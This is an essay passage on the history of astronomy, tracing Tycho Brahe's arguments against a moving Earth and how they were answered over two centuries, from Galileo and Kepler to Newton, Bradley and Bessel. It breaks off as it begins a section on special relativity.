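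Astronomers had been calculating the sizes of stars by Tycho's method for some 1,400 years, so his readers had no reason to distrust it as new. Ptolemy had noticed that the stars look the same from every part of the Earth, and concluded that the Earth is a point compared with their distance. From their apparent widths he then calculated that the most prominent stars were more than four times as wide as the Earth. If the Earth's orbit is also a point compared with the distance of the stars, the same reasoning makes those stars several times as wide as the orbit. *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (Graney, 2023) suggests that Tycho got the idea from an old theological puzzle, which Augustine had discussed, about why Genesis calls the Moon a "great light" when astronomers find it smaller than the stars. This is a guess, because although Tycho mentions both Augustine and the great lights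 in one long sentence of the letter of November 1589, he does not connect them, and he never says that his argument came from the puzzle.

### Rothmann's answer

Rothmann had been exchanging letters with Tycho since 1586. In October 1588 he defended Copernicus by arguing that only Copernicus had explained why the planets' backward motions are linked to the Sun. This was a good argument against Ptolemy but not against Tycho, whose system explained the same thing.

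When Tycho sent Rothmann the calculation of star sizes, Rothmann accepted the arithmetic but denied that the result was absurd. He asked what was wrong with a star of the third magnitude being as large as the Earth's orbit, and said Tycho would have to prove that this conflicted with God's will or with nature. Rothmann added that a greater king deserves a larger palace, and that even the largest universe would be nothing beside an infinite Creator. In 1576, the English Copernican Thomas Digges had similarly described the region of the stars as the court of God.

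Tycho agreed that a finite world can bear no proportion to an infinite God, but replied that its parts are in proportion to one another, like those of the human body in Albrecht Dürer's drawings. He saw order and measure everywhere else in nature, but none in a universe where the stars dwarf the Sun and a huge void separates them from Saturn. In his book on the new star of 1572, he wrote that God "loves appropriate order, not confusion and disorder".

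The Copernicans did appeal to God's power, as modern accounts stress, but Tycho also relied on a premise about God. To conclude that very large stars were absurd, he had to assume that God would not want to create them. Rothmann was right that no observation or known law ruled out giant stars. But his appeal to an infinite Creator could justify a universe of any size, so it did not make the heliocentric theory more probable.

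Tycho had a respectable argument even without the theology. Copernicus's theory required every visible star to be vastly larger than any other known body, and it did not explain why. Tycho's system accounted for the planets equally well without requiring such enormous stars. An impartial astronomer could reasonably have considered the giant stars a serious objection to the heliocentric theory, though not a refutation.

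Rothmann later visited Hven, and Tycho reported having talked him out of Copernicanism. Rothmann seems to have changed his mind, but he then dropped out of sight, and Tredwell and Barker regard his final views as unknown.

### Falling stones and a heavy Earth

In the letter about star sizes, Tycho also argued that if the Earth turned, a lead ball dropped from a high tower should land far from the tower's foot. Elsewhere he argued that a cannonball fired in the direction of the Earth's motion should travel farther than one fired the opposite way. Blair points out that neither argument was new and that Tycho could have read both in the work of the Wittenberg astronomer Caspar Peucer.

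At Hven's latitude, a turning Earth would carry the ground eastward at about 260 metres a second. A ball dropped from a 20-metre tower takes about two seconds to fall, and in that time the tower would move more than 500 metres, so the ball was expected to land that far behind it. Balls actually land at the foot of the tower, which seemed to count heavily against a turning Earth.

The ball would fall behind the tower only if it stopped sharing the tower's motion once released. It does not, but believing that it would was reasonable under Aristotle's physics, in which a heavy body left to itself moves towards the centre. Galileo did not publish his work on the principle now called inertia until decades later. Still, Tycho already accepted part of the answer. In a letter of 1587 he dismissed the Scottish poet George Buchanan's claim that a turning Earth would throw the sea and air into commotion,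 because they would turn with it. He never explained why the air should share the Earth's motion and a lead ball should not. By the standards of the 1580s, the argument from the falling ball was strong but incomplete, and it counted mainly against the daily rotation.

Tycho's objection that the Earth is too heavy and sluggish to move rested on the same physics, in which fast circular motion is natural only to the matter of the heavens. He hesitated once, in 1584, when he wrote to Henry Brucaeus, a professor at Rostock, that a turning Earth would account for the daily motion of the sky just as well as turning heavens, and by a "more convenient short-cut". He then decided that so fast a motion suited the fine matter of the sky better than a dense and heavy body. That was a sensible conclusion for an astronomer with no alternative to Aristotle's physics. The heaviness objection was his broadest,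 because it applied to both of the Earth's supposed motions.

### Scripture

Tycho described the Bible's authority as the strongest objection to a moving Earth after physics. Rothmann replied in September 1588 that the biblical writers had written for everyone and had adapted their language to ordinary understanding. Otherwise, he said, Genesis would imply that the Moon is larger than the stars, which astronomers could prove false.

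In February 1589 Tycho conceded that Moses had called the Moon great because of its light, and had left out the details of astronomy because he was addressing a simple people. But he maintained that the prophets knew more about nature than the common people and had not spoken untruths in adapting their words. He was more flexible about biblical passages that seemed to support solid celestial spheres, which he set aside by citing others that pointed to a fluid sky.

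Most of Tycho's contemporaries would have taken the scriptural objection seriously. Dreyer adds that a salaried astronomer in Denmark had practical reasons to be careful, since the king had recently dismissed the theologian Niels Hemmingsen on suspicion of Calvinist leanings, but he finds it hard to say how much this influenced Tycho. The objection was a weak reason to think that the Earth is at rest, even then, because Rothmann's way of reading the Bible was already established and Tycho used it himself when it suited him.

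### Comets that do not move backwards

Tycho thought comets disproved Copernicus mathematically. He had watched two pass near the point opposite the Sun, where an outer planet would appear to move backwards, and neither had appeared to do so. He argued that if the planets' backward motion were only an effect of the Earth's movement, the comets should have shown it too. He described the argument to Peucer in 1588, and in 1590 he boasted to Magini that it would refute the Earth's motion "even mathematically".

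This was his worst argument, and he could have seen why. He believed comets circle the Sun, as the planets do. Anything that circles the Sun should show the same backward motion in his system as in Copernicus's, because the distances and directions between the Earth, the Sun and the comet are identical in both. The comets therefore counted as much against his own system as against Copernicus's. The real explanation, as Dreyer observes, is that comets can move in orbits very different from those of planets. Tycho had come close to it, since he thought comets only imperfectly imitate the planets' regular motion.

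### The distance of Mars

Before he relied on comets, Tycho had a better test, which was to measure the distance of Mars. In Copernicus's system Mars sometimes comes nearer to the Earth than the Sun does, but in Ptolemy's it never does. To find out which was true, Tycho proposed to observe Mars when it was opposite the Sun, once soon after it rose and again shortly before it set. Between the two observations his line of sight to Mars would shift by a large part of the Earth's width, and the nearer Mars was, the more its position against the stars would change.

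Astronomers express this effect as the angle that the Earth's radius would fill as seen from the planet. The Sun was supposed to be 1,150 Earth radii away, which gives an angle of 3 minutes of arc. In the winter of 1582–83 Copernicus's theory put Mars at about two-thirds of the Sun's distance, so its angle would be 3 divided by two-thirds, or 4.5 minutes. Gingerich and Voelkel, in *Tycho Brahe's Copernican Campaign*, give this as the parallax that Tycho expected to find if Copernicus was right. If Ptolemy was right, it would be less than 3 minutes. Tycho could measure to one minute, so the test looked decisive.

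In 1584 Tycho told Brucaeus that, from very frequent and precise observations, he had found a parallax for Mars much smaller than Copernicus's theory required. He concluded that Mars was farther away than the Sun and that the Earth had no yearly motion.

In 1584 Tycho had reported that Mars did not come closer to the Earth than the Sun, which would have refuted both Copernicus's system and the one Tycho later adopted. In 1588 he told Peucer that Mars did come closer and had a larger parallax than the Sun, "in agreement with the Copernican numbers". According to Blair, he was describing the same observations of 1582–83. Between the two reports he had adopted his own system, in which Mars must come as close to the Earth as it does in Copernicus's.

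Neither report could be fully right, because Tycho had the wrong distance for the Sun. He took the Sun's parallax to be 3 minutes of arc, but it is about 9 seconds. Mars has a parallax of about 13 seconds at two-thirds of the Sun's distance, and never more than about 23 seconds even at its closest. No naked-eye instrument could have detected a parallax that small. In 1584 Tycho saw little or no parallax, which was roughly right, but he compared it with his false value for the Sun and wrongly concluded that Mars does not come nearer than the Sun. He correctly reported in 1588 that Mars does come nearer, but the large parallax he cited as evidence did not exist.

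Gingerich explains how Tycho could have come to believe that he had detected a parallax for Mars. When Tycho repeated the observations in 1585, he got a negative parallax, which would place Mars farther away than infinity. He suspected that the atmosphere had caused the error. Air bends light and makes objects near the horizon look higher than they are, while parallax makes them look lower. An astronomer who subtracts too much for the bending will therefore place the planet too low and mistake the difference for parallax. Tycho drew up two tables of corrections, one based on the Sun and one on the stars. He applied the solar table to a new series of observations in 1587 and found the parallax that Copernicus's theory predicted.

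The solar table was wrong because of the same mistaken distance to the Sun. Tycho routinely corrected the Sun's height for a supposed parallax of 3 minutes, and Moesgaard shows that he then exaggerated the bending of sunlight to make his figures agree. At low altitudes his solar corrections were 4.5 minutes larger than his corrections for stars, which were sound between about 4 and 17 degrees above the horizon. The mistaken distance therefore made the test look possible and also helped to produce a false positive result. Moesgaard adds that Tycho could have learned from his own observations that the Sun's parallax was at most a fraction of a minute, had he not trusted the traditional value.

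The faulty table explains why Tycho believed in a large parallax after 1587, but not why he said he had found it in 1582–83, although he had earlier reported the opposite. Kepler blamed an assistant for a muddled calculation, but the notes turned out to be in Tycho's handwriting. The historian Christine Schofield suggests a lapse of memory. Blair thinks the change makes sense only in light of his new system, and Gingerich and Voelkel raise the possibility that he was being evasive because he wanted observations to support it. The dates add to this suspicion. In his 1588 book, Tycho wrote that he had worked out the system four years before, which Dreyer takes to mean 1583. But he would hardly have told Brucaeus in 1584 that Mars was farther away than the Sun if he had already been committed to that system.

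Tycho later worked out a new table of corrections from observations of Jupiter and, by Gingerich's account, discovered his mistake. He stopped mentioning the parallax in his letters, but the claim that Mars comes nearer than the Sun still appeared in the book on the new star, published in 1602, after his death. Because of his reputation for accuracy, later writers cited this supposed measurement as evidence for the heliocentric theory.

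### Did the evidence lead him to his conclusion?

The order of events suggests that Tycho's measurements did not lead him to reject a moving Earth. Blair traces the rejection to a lecture he gave in Copenhagen in 1574, when he was twenty-seven. He praised Copernicus's mathematics, called the Earth's motion contrary to physical principles, and promised to show how the same numbers could work with the Earth at rest. He had not yet founded his observatory, tracked the comet of 1577 or tried to measure the distance of Mars. He sent Rothmann the star sizes fifteen years after the lecture.

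Scientific American describes Tycho more favourably, as an accomplished observer whose system fitted the available data better than Copernicus's did. This is true of the stars, if one accepts their apparent widths and regards giant stars as incredible, but not of the planets, for which the two systems are equivalent.

Tycho's later conduct supports Blair's view. When he could no longer use the Mars observations against Copernicus, he used the comets instead in his letter to Peucer, although they counted equally against his own system. He also collected errors in Copernicus's numbers, and wrote in 1595 that a wrong value for the shape of Mars's orbit by itself weakened the case for a moving Earth. As Blair says, an astronomer could have corrected any of these numbers and left the Earth in motion. Tycho judged arguments against Copernicus more leniently than his own measurements of the stars.

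Tycho did change his mind on other questions, however. He gave up Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets and the belief in solid spheres, and he came to distrust the Copernican numbers he had praised in 1574. He also kept looking for stellar parallax, which would have been strong evidence that the Earth moves. Nobody knows whether finding it would have changed his mind.

Tycho's motives don't settle whether he was right to reject the theory on the evidence he had. His physical objection of 1574 was good at the time because it rested on the best physics available. The star-size argument came later, and an astronomer who badly wanted the Earth to move would have got the same figures from the same measurements, as Rothmann did. Even without the comets, the Mars parallax and the biblical passages, an astronomer around 1590 would have had those two reasons for doubt.

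By then the heliocentric theory looked worse than its best rival, which had not clearly been the case in 1570. Copernicus's great advantage over Ptolemy was that he could explain why the planets' motions depend on the Sun. Tycho's system gave the same explanation without a moving Earth or giant stars.

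## How were Tycho's objections answered, and how long did it take?

Tycho died in 1601, a few years before the invention of the telescope. Astronomers answered his objections one at a time over more than two centuries. By 1687 Newton could explain why a moving Earth doesn't leave falling stones behind, but nobody fully explained the apparent discs of the stars until 1835, or measured a star's yearly shift until 1838. Most astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion more than a century before those last two answers.

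### The phases of Venus

Observations with the telescope first counted against Ptolemy's system. In the autumn of 1610 Galileo began observing Venus, and over the following months he saw it go through phases like the Moon's. Venus was almost fully lit when it looked small, which meant it was far away, and it narrowed to a crescent as it appeared larger.

Ptolemy's system cannot produce both a crescent Venus and a nearly full one. The centre of Venus's epicycle always lies in line with the Sun, and astronomers usually placed the whole epicycle between the Earth and the Sun. The Sun would then always light mostly the side of Venus that faces away from us, and we would never see more than a crescent. If the epicycle lay beyond the Sun, we would never see a crescent at all. Venus can show both phases only if it passes in front of the Sun and behind it, which means it circles the Sun.

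Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system, at the same distances from the Sun and the Earth as in Copernicus's, so the two systems predict the same phases. Johann Georg Locher, a student of the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner, published a fold-out picture of the phases in 1614 and agreed that Venus circles the Sun. An excerpt in Church Life Journal from a book by Christopher Graney describes how Locher still rejected a moving Earth and wanted a system like Tycho's.

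Other discoveries weakened Tycho's objection that the Earth, unlike the heavens, is too heavy to move. Galileo found mountains on the Moon and spots on the Sun. Vanin (2026) stresses these discoveries in *The Tychonic System* and adds that Tycho's own work on the new star of 1572 and the comet of 1577 had already undermined Aristotle's distinction between the heavens and the Earth. If the Moon and planets resemble the Earth, heaviness is no longer a special reason for the Earth to stand still, although the resemblance is not evidence that the Earth moves.

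### Copernicans accept the giant stars

Tycho had calculated that if the Earth circles the Sun, even the faintest visible stars must be dozens of times wider than the Sun. Kepler agreed. In his 1606 book on a new star, he supposed that the ratio of the stars' distance to Saturn's distance equals the ratio of Saturn's distance to the Sun's width. That put the stars about 34 million Earth radii away. From there, Saturn's whole orbit would look three minutes of arc wide. Sirius looked about four minutes wide to Kepler, so it had to be larger than the whole planetary system.

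*The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (Graney, 2019) recounts that Kepler denied this was absurd. He said that animals also differ enormously in size, and that a 120-foot serpent described by Pliny was 100,000 times as long as a mite. He also said that Saturn travels about 300 German miles an hour in Copernicus's system, but would have to travel more than two million if the heavens turned round the Earth every day. Kepler found it easier to believe in a vast thing at rest than in a small thing moving so fast. He concluded that the scale of the universe teaches us "the immensity of divine power".

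Like Maestlin's similar argument, the comparison of speeds supported only the Earth's daily rotation. An astronomer could avoid both the great speeds and the giant stars by adopting the system Nicolaus Reymers had proposed in 1588, in which the Earth rotated at the centre and the planets circled the Sun as it circled the Earth.

In 1629 the Dutch minister Philips Lansbergen wrote a popular defence of Copernicus. He accepted that each star is about as large as the Earth's orbit, and compared the region of the stars to a forecourt of God's palace. Locher and Scheiner, who opposed Copernicus, called such appeals to God "laughable", and in 1631 the astronomer Peter Crüger wrote that he didn't understand how the Copernican system could survive the problem of star sizes.

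### Star discs in small telescopes

The first telescopes reduced the problem but did not remove it. In 1614 the German astronomer Simon Marius reported that bright stars look round through a telescope, and he took this as support for Tycho. In 1617 Galileo measured the two stars of the pair Mizar as 6 and 4 seconds of arc wide. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, he put first-magnitude stars at no more than 5 seconds and sixth-magnitude stars at five-sixths of a second. Tycho's widths for both magnitudes had been 24 times as large.

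Galileo thought he could answer Tycho by supposing that a sixth-magnitude star is as wide as the Sun. The Sun looks 1,800 seconds of arc wide and the star 5/6 of a second, so the star must be 2,160 times as far away. Galileo claimed that the Earth's yearly motion would make no visible difference at that distance, but Graney (2010), in *Riccioli Measures the Stars*, points out that it would. The Earth's orbit is two Sun-distances across, so the star would shift by 2/2,160 of a radian, or just over three minutes of arc, and Tycho could have measured a third of that. For the shift to be too small to detect, the stars had to be farther away than Galileo supposed, and therefore wider than the Sun.

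The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured the apparent widths of stars more systematically in Bologna around the start of 1650. He and his colleague Francesco Maria Grimaldi drew Jupiter's disc to scale, divided its width into 200 parts, and judged each star's width against the drawing. Other observers repeated the comparisons. Riccioli covered the telescope's lens except for a small round hole, which removed the stray rays around a star and left a clean disc. He found that Sirius was 18 arcseconds wide and the much fainter Alcor less than 5.

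The star sizes calculated this way depended on the smallest shift astronomers could detect. If the limit was still Tycho's one minute of arc, Sirius would be 18/60 as wide as the Earth's orbit, or about 65 times as wide as the Sun, compared with about 440 times by Tycho's figures. But Riccioli believed that telescopes could now reveal a shift of about 20 seconds of arc across the whole orbit, which would make Sirius nine-tenths as wide as the orbit, or nearly 200 times as wide as the Sun.

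Vanin makes a good case that this limit was too optimistic. Astronomers didn't generally have measuring devices inside their telescopes until the 1660s, so for this purpose they could hardly do better than Tycho. The Dutch Copernican Martinus Hortensius had also published smaller estimates of the stars' discs in 1633, between 2 and 10 seconds wide. With those widths and a limit of one minute, the stars would only need to be about 7 to 36 times as wide as the Sun. That was still surprising, but some stars are that large. Arcturus, one of the brightest in the sky, is about 25 times as wide.

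### Why a telescope shows a star as a disc

All of these discs came from diffraction, the spreading of light waves that pass through an opening. When a star's light enters a telescope, waves from every part of the opening reach the centre of the image in step and reinforce one another. Away from the centre, waves from different parts of the opening have travelled different distances, so they arrive out of step. At a certain distance from the centre they cancel, which leaves a dark ring. Even a perfect telescope therefore turns a point of light into a small bright disc surrounded by faint rings. A narrower opening makes the disc larger because the waves cancel farther from the centre.

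The English astronomer George Airy worked out the pattern in 1835. If the opening has a radius of *a* inches, the light falls to half its central strength at 1.17/*a* seconds of arc from the centre, to a tenth at 1.97/*a*, and to zero at 2.76/*a*. These distances are the same for every star, but the eye cannot see light below a certain strength, so it sees more of a bright star's disc than of a faint one's. Bright stars therefore looked wider, which had seemed to confirm that the discs were real.

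Riccioli's hole had a radius of about a quarter of an inch. For a hole that size, Airy's figures give a disc about 9 arcseconds wide for a faint star, if the eye sees the disc only out to half its central brightness, and about 16 arcseconds for a bright star seen out to a tenth. These widths are close to many of Riccioli's measurements. Vanin finds it strange that Riccioli measured discs about twice as wide as Galileo's, despite having better telescopes. The small hole probably explains this, since it would have widened the discs that Riccioli was trying to clean up.

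Some astronomers doubted the discs long before anyone could explain them. In 1637 the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks saw stars in the Pleiades vanish instantly as the Moon passed in front of them. The Moon moves about half a second of arc in each second of time, so a disc 4 seconds of arc wide should take seven or eight seconds to disappear. Horrocks died in 1641 without publishing his work. Christiaan Huygens argued in 1659 that stars are points, because they appear smaller through smoked glass. In 1674 Robert Hooke reported that a star seen by daylight through a 36-foot telescope was only a few sixtieths of a second of arc wide. He said this fully answered a "grand objection" of the anti-Copernicans.

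These observations did not convince everyone. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) reports that Johannes Hevelius published the widths of 19 stars in 1662, and that John Flamsteed thought the soot on Huygens's glass had merely made real discs look smaller. Jacques Cassini measured the disc of Sirius at 5 arcseconds as late as 1717. Edmond Halley replied in 1720 that the disc was probably an optical illusion, since bright stars vanish instantly when they pass behind the Moon. In 1805 William Herschel listed the conditions that change the size of what he called spurious discs. Astronomers had good evidence by the 1670s that the discs were not real, but a full explanation took another 160 years.

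### Riccioli's 126 arguments

Riccioli published his star measurements in 1651 in the *Almagestum Novum*, a survey of astronomy that also discusses 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) summarises them all. Riccioli thought that anti-Copernicans could answer all 49 and that Copernicans could answer most of the 77, and he dismissed some on each side as foolish. Only two of the 77 were religious, and he rejected both. He relied on a few arguments that he thought Copernicans could not answer, and gave the most weight to the one based on the star discs.

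Tycho's second main argument concerned falling bodies and cannonballs. Galileo had already answered Tycho's version of it in the *Dialogue*, where he described a closed cabin on a smoothly moving ship. Drops of water in the cabin fall straight down and butterflies fly equally easily in every direction, because they share the ship's motion. A ball dropped from a tower likewise shares the tower's motion.

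Riccioli saw that this answer was incomplete, because the Earth turns while a ship travels in a straight line. The top of a tower is farther from the Earth's axis than its foot and moves slightly faster, so a dropped ball should land a little to the east. A cannonball fired north should also drift east, because the ground it came from moves faster than the ground it is heading for. Riccioli believed the best gunners could put a shot into the muzzle of an enemy's cannon, and argued that they would have noticed this drift.

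His physics was right, but he overestimated the gunners. For a shot that takes four seconds to travel a kilometre at the latitude of Bologna, the drift is only about 20 centimetres. The eastward drift of a falling ball is

*d* = ⅓ *ω g t*³ cos *φ*,

where *ω* is the Earth's rate of turning in radians per second, *g* the acceleration of a falling body, *t* the time of the fall and *φ* the latitude. A ball dropped from a 20-metre tower on Tycho's island lands roughly one millimetre east of the foot, whereas Tycho's argument put it hundreds of metres to the west.

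In November 1679 Newton suggested to Hooke that a fall of 20 or 30 yards might be enough to reveal the Earth's rotation. A falling object drifts east by one or two millimetres over that height, and Hooke's attempt to detect this failed. In 1791 Giovanni Battista Guglielmini dropped balls from a tower in Bologna where Riccioli had timed falling weights, and reported an eastward drift, though his figure was too large. Ferdinand Reich got a much better result in 1831, in a mine shaft in Saxony about 158 metres deep. His balls landed an average of 28 millimetres to the east, almost exactly as predicted. Léon Foucault gave a more famous demonstration in 1851 with a long pendulum, whose direction of swing slowly turned relative to the floor.

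### What Kepler's laws added

Tycho's own observations provided some of the best evidence for the heliocentric theory. Kepler inherited them and spent years trying to fit an orbit to Mars. Kuhn explains in *The Copernican Revolution* that some of the models Kepler discarded were never wrong by more than 8 minutes of arc, which would have satisfied any earlier astronomer. Tycho's planetary positions were normally accurate to about 4 minutes, so Kepler kept looking. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

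Kepler published the Rudolphine Tables, based on these laws, in 1627, and they were clearly better than any others in use. In November 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted. Kuhn thinks Kepler's work would almost certainly have converted all astronomers in the end. But his tables, like the earlier Copernican ones, could not by themselves show that the Earth moves.

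A law that Kepler announced in 1619 was harder to reconcile with Tycho's system. The square of the time a planet takes to circle the Sun, divided by the cube of its average distance from the Sun, is the same for every planet. The Earth fits this rule if it is a planet. In Tycho's system the Sun and Moon both circle the Earth, so the rule should apply to them. The Sun takes about 13.4 times as long as the Moon to go round, so it should be about 5.6 times as far away (the cube root of 13.4 squared). Tycho put it about 20 times as far away, and the true figure is about 390.

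A follower of Tycho could reply that the law holds only for bodies circling the Sun, but this reply became weaker when astronomers found that Jupiter's moons, and later Saturn's, obey it too. Vanin thinks the law effectively refuted Tycho, but concedes that Kepler's ideas about orbits had little influence on the European continent at first.

### A physics for a moving Earth

Before Newton, Copernicans could not properly explain what keeps the Earth going round the Sun. In the *Dialogue*, Galileo suggested that natural motion is circular, and that a falling stone really moves at a constant speed along an arc of a circle. Riccioli timed weights dropped from the tower in Bologna and found that they accelerated far more than this idea allowed. So in 1651, Riccioli's experiments were evidence against the physics Galileo had offered in support of Copernicus.

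Newton's *Principia* of 1687 explained how the Earth could keep moving. A moving body continues in a straight line unless a force acts on it, so the Earth needs no push to keep it going, only a force that bends its path towards the Sun. Newton showed that gravity, if it weakens with the square of the distance, would produce Kepler's ellipses and his rule relating a planet's orbital period to its distance from the Sun. The same theory accounted for the paths of comets, including the long, narrow orbit of the comet of 1680, which answered Tycho's argument from the comets.

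The theory also gave astronomers a way to decide between Tycho's system and Copernicus's. Two bodies that attract each other both circle their common centre of gravity, which is nearer to the heavier one. Newton compared the masses of the Sun and planets using the motions of the bodies that circle them, and found that the Sun has many thousands of times as much matter as the Earth. The Sun must therefore stay almost still while the Earth goes round it, whereas in Tycho's system the much lighter Earth would have to hold the Sun in orbit.

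Measurements from a French expedition also helped. In 1672 Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set in Paris ran slow at Cayenne, near the equator. Newton explained this by the Earth's rotation, which reduces the effective pull of gravity there and makes the Earth bulge. Richer also observed Mars while Giovanni Domenico Cassini observed it from Paris. Their results gave the Sun a parallax of about 9.5 seconds of arc, far less than the 3 minutes Tycho had assumed, which is why the test on Mars he had trusted in the 1580s could never have worked.

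### When did most astronomers accept it?

At the end of 1600 only a handful of astronomers clearly believed that the Earth circles the Sun. Kuhn judged that by the middle of the seventeenth century it was difficult to find an important astronomer who was not a Copernican, and that by the end of the century it was impossible. His first date is probably too early, since Riccioli, an important astronomer, published his case against Copernicus in 1651. In 1674 Hooke wrote that "the more knowing and judicious" had adopted the Copernican view, though he still thought Riccioli worth answering. Many Protestant universities still taught the Ptolemaic, Tychonic and Copernican systems side by side in the last decades of the century.

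Historians also disagree about how many people adopted Tycho's system in the meantime. Kuhn says it won over most of the technically skilled astronomers who rejected Copernicus. Vanin replies that almost nobody except the Jesuits adopted it. They disagree partly because Vanin uses a strict definition of Tycho's system. For example, Tycho's pupil Christen Sørensen published tables in 1622 for a version in which the Earth turns daily, and Vanin excludes that version.

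Published opinions are an imperfect guide to what astronomers believed. Rome condemned the heliocentric theory in 1616 and Galileo in 1633, and after that Catholic astronomers could not openly endorse it. In 1634 René Descartes wrote that Scheiner must privately share Copernicus's opinion. Fear of ridicule had kept some people quiet even before the ban. Galileo admitted in 1597 that it had stopped him from publishing, and Intellectual Mathematics' *Heliocentrism before the telescope* argues that, given this fear, eleven open Copernicans by 1600 was a large number.

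Most leading astronomers who were free to choose had probably accepted the Earth's motion by the 1670s or 1680s, and nearly all of them had by 1700, about 150 years after Copernicus published but almost 140 years before anyone measured stellar parallax. The earlier converts relied on the system's simplicity, Kepler's tables and Galileo's discoveries. According to Graney, the historian Owen Gingerich thinks Newton's coherent theory finally persuaded astronomers, even though they had no direct observational proof.

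### Were they justified?

An astronomer in 1650 had good reasons to prefer the heliocentric theory. Kepler had found laws that covered the Earth and the planets alike, the heavens no longer seemed to be made of special matter, and Galileo had explained why falling bodies are not left behind by a moving Earth. But nobody had yet developed a sound physics of orbits or fully answered Riccioli's main arguments. An astronomer could reasonably think the theory was probably true or consider the question open.

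After 1687 it was hard to justify rejecting the theory. Astronomers still could not detect stellar parallax or the eastward drift of a falling ball, but they now had independent reasons to expect both effects to be tiny. Newton had predicted that the drift would be very small. In a book published in 1698, Huygens compared the brightness of Sirius with that of the Sun. He assumed that the two give out equal light and calculated that Sirius was 27,664 times as far away as the Sun. A star at that distance would shift by only about 15 seconds of arc in a year, a quarter of Tycho's limit. Sirius is actually about twenty times as far away as Huygens calculated.

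### Direct evidence at last

In 1674 Hooke announced that he had found a yearly shift in the star Gamma Draconis. He was mistaken. James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux began observing the same star in December 1725 to check his claim, and found that it moved back and forth by about 40 seconds of arc over the year. This could not be parallax, because the star reached its extreme positions three months away from the dates expected for parallax.

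In 1729 Bradley published the explanation, now called the aberration of starlight. Starlight takes a short time to travel down a telescope, and during that time the Earth carries the telescope sideways. An observer must therefore tilt it slightly forward, as you tilt an umbrella when you walk through falling rain. The angle is roughly the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. With modern values this is 30 kilometres a second divided by 300,000, or 0.0001 radians, about 20 seconds of arc. Six months later the Earth is moving the opposite way and the tilt reverses, so the star appears to move by about 40 seconds. This was the first direct evidence of the Earth's yearly motion.

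Bradley also concluded that the star's parallax must be less than one second of arc. Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838, for the star 61 Cygni. His value was about 0.31 seconds, so the star shifts by about 0.63 seconds as the Earth crosses its orbit. That is roughly a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. Gingerich remarks that there was no great celebration among scientists, because Newton had already settled the matter.

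### How scientific was the opposition?

In *Setting Aside All Authority*, Graney (2015) challenges the belief that religion or loyalty to Aristotle was the main motive for opposing Copernicus. He points to writers such as Francesco Ingoli, a clergyman who wrote Galileo an essay in January 1616 with thirteen mathematical arguments, five physical ones and four theological ones. Ingoli invited him to answer only the weightier mathematical and physical arguments. Galileo later suspected that the essay had influenced Rome's decision against Copernicus that year. In *Riccioli Revisited*, Post (2016) welcomed the book and agreed that Riccioli's conclusion was not unfounded given what people knew at the time.

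Other scholars think Graney goes too far. Finocchiaro (2017), in *Reply to Chris Graney, Letter to the Editor*, accuses him of replacing one myth with the opposite myth, that the scientific arguments clearly favoured a stationary Earth until the second half of the seventeenth century. Vanin argues that Riccioli rejected Copernicus for doctrinal reasons, and quotes a passage that praises Copernicus's genius so warmly that several historians have suspected Riccioli of secretly agreeing with him. Vanin also blames Tycho for the star-size argument, because Tycho could have noticed that stars look much smaller at twilight than in full darkness, as Galileo later pointed out. The criticism is fair, but Kepler and other skilled observers of the time accepted widths as large as Tycho's or larger.

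Galileo's observations of double stars are also in dispute. If two stars lie in almost the same direction but at very different distances, the nearer one should appear to move against the farther one during the year. *Multiplicity of stellar systems in the solar neighbourhood* (2025) credits Galileo with proposing this as a way to measure parallax. In 2005 the historian Harald Siebert argued that Galileo had planned to use Mizar and the Trapezium, a group of stars in Orion, this way. Galileo reckoned that the brighter star of Mizar was as wide as the Sun and 300 times as far away, so it should have moved more than 11 minutes of arc to either side of its average position. Its companion was only 15 seconds of arc away, so Galileo could not have missed such a movement, yet he recorded none. Graney went on to argue that publishing the result would have considerably delayed the acceptance of Copernicus's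 theory.

Vanin replies that there is no evidence that Galileo observed the Trapezium to find parallax, and that one pair of stars could prove little, because the two stars of Mizar might be close together in space and so shift together. Vanin also rejects Siebert's claim that Galileo used the *Dialogue* to suggest that nobody had ever tried such a test. Galileo wrote there that if anyone had looked for the shift, they had not done so accurately enough. Vanin is right that the observation did not refute Copernicus, and the stars of Mizar are companions. But in his published reply to Tycho, Galileo assumed that the discs were real and that stars are about as large as the Sun. Mizar should have made him doubt that both were true, unless he suspected that the two stars were neighbours.

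Graney is persuasive about the content of the debate. Hooke, a committed Copernican with no reason to flatter his opponents, treated the star sizes as a serious objection. But the number of scientific arguments in Riccioli's book is not evidence of why he held his view, because a Jesuit in 1651 was not free to publish the opposite conclusion. The star-size objection also did not stop the heliocentric theory from gaining support, since many astronomers accepted the theory while others were still measuring the stars' discs.

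### The objections and their answers

The dates below are those of the main published answers, except where the table says otherwise.

| Tycho's objection | What was wrong with it | When shown |
|---|---|---|
| Falling bodies would be left behind | They keep the Earth's motion, apart from a tiny eastward drift | 1632–1687; drift measured 1791–1831 |
| The Earth is too heavy to move | Motion needs no constant push, and the Sun is far heavier | 1687 |
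| The stars show no yearly shift | The shift is too small for the naked eye | 1838 |
| The stars would have to be gigantic | Their visible discs are an optical effect | Good evidence 1659–1720; explained 1835 |
| Comets do not move backwards as planets do | Their orbits are unlike those of planets | 1687 |
| Mars is farther away than the Sun (withdrawn by 1588) | The Sun's distance was about 20 times too small | 1672 (measurement) |
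| The Bible describes a stationary Earth | Its authors used everyday language | Rothmann's reply, 1588; Rome dropped its general ban in 1758 |

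## Did experiments count against special relativity when it was new?

Astronomers accepted the heliocentric theory long before anyone measured the stellar parallax it predicted. By contrast, a careful experiment appeared to contradict special relativity within months of its publication in September 1905, and two rival theories fitted the measurements better.

### What the theory claimed

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, began with a magnet and a piece of wire. When either one moves towards the other, a current flows in the wire, and it depends only on their relative motion. Yet physicists explained the current in one way if the magnet was moving through the ether and in another way if the wire was. Einstein thought this distinction unnecessary, and built his theory on two assumptions:

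- The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at a steady speed in a straight line.
- Light in empty space travels at the same speed for all of them, however its source is moving.

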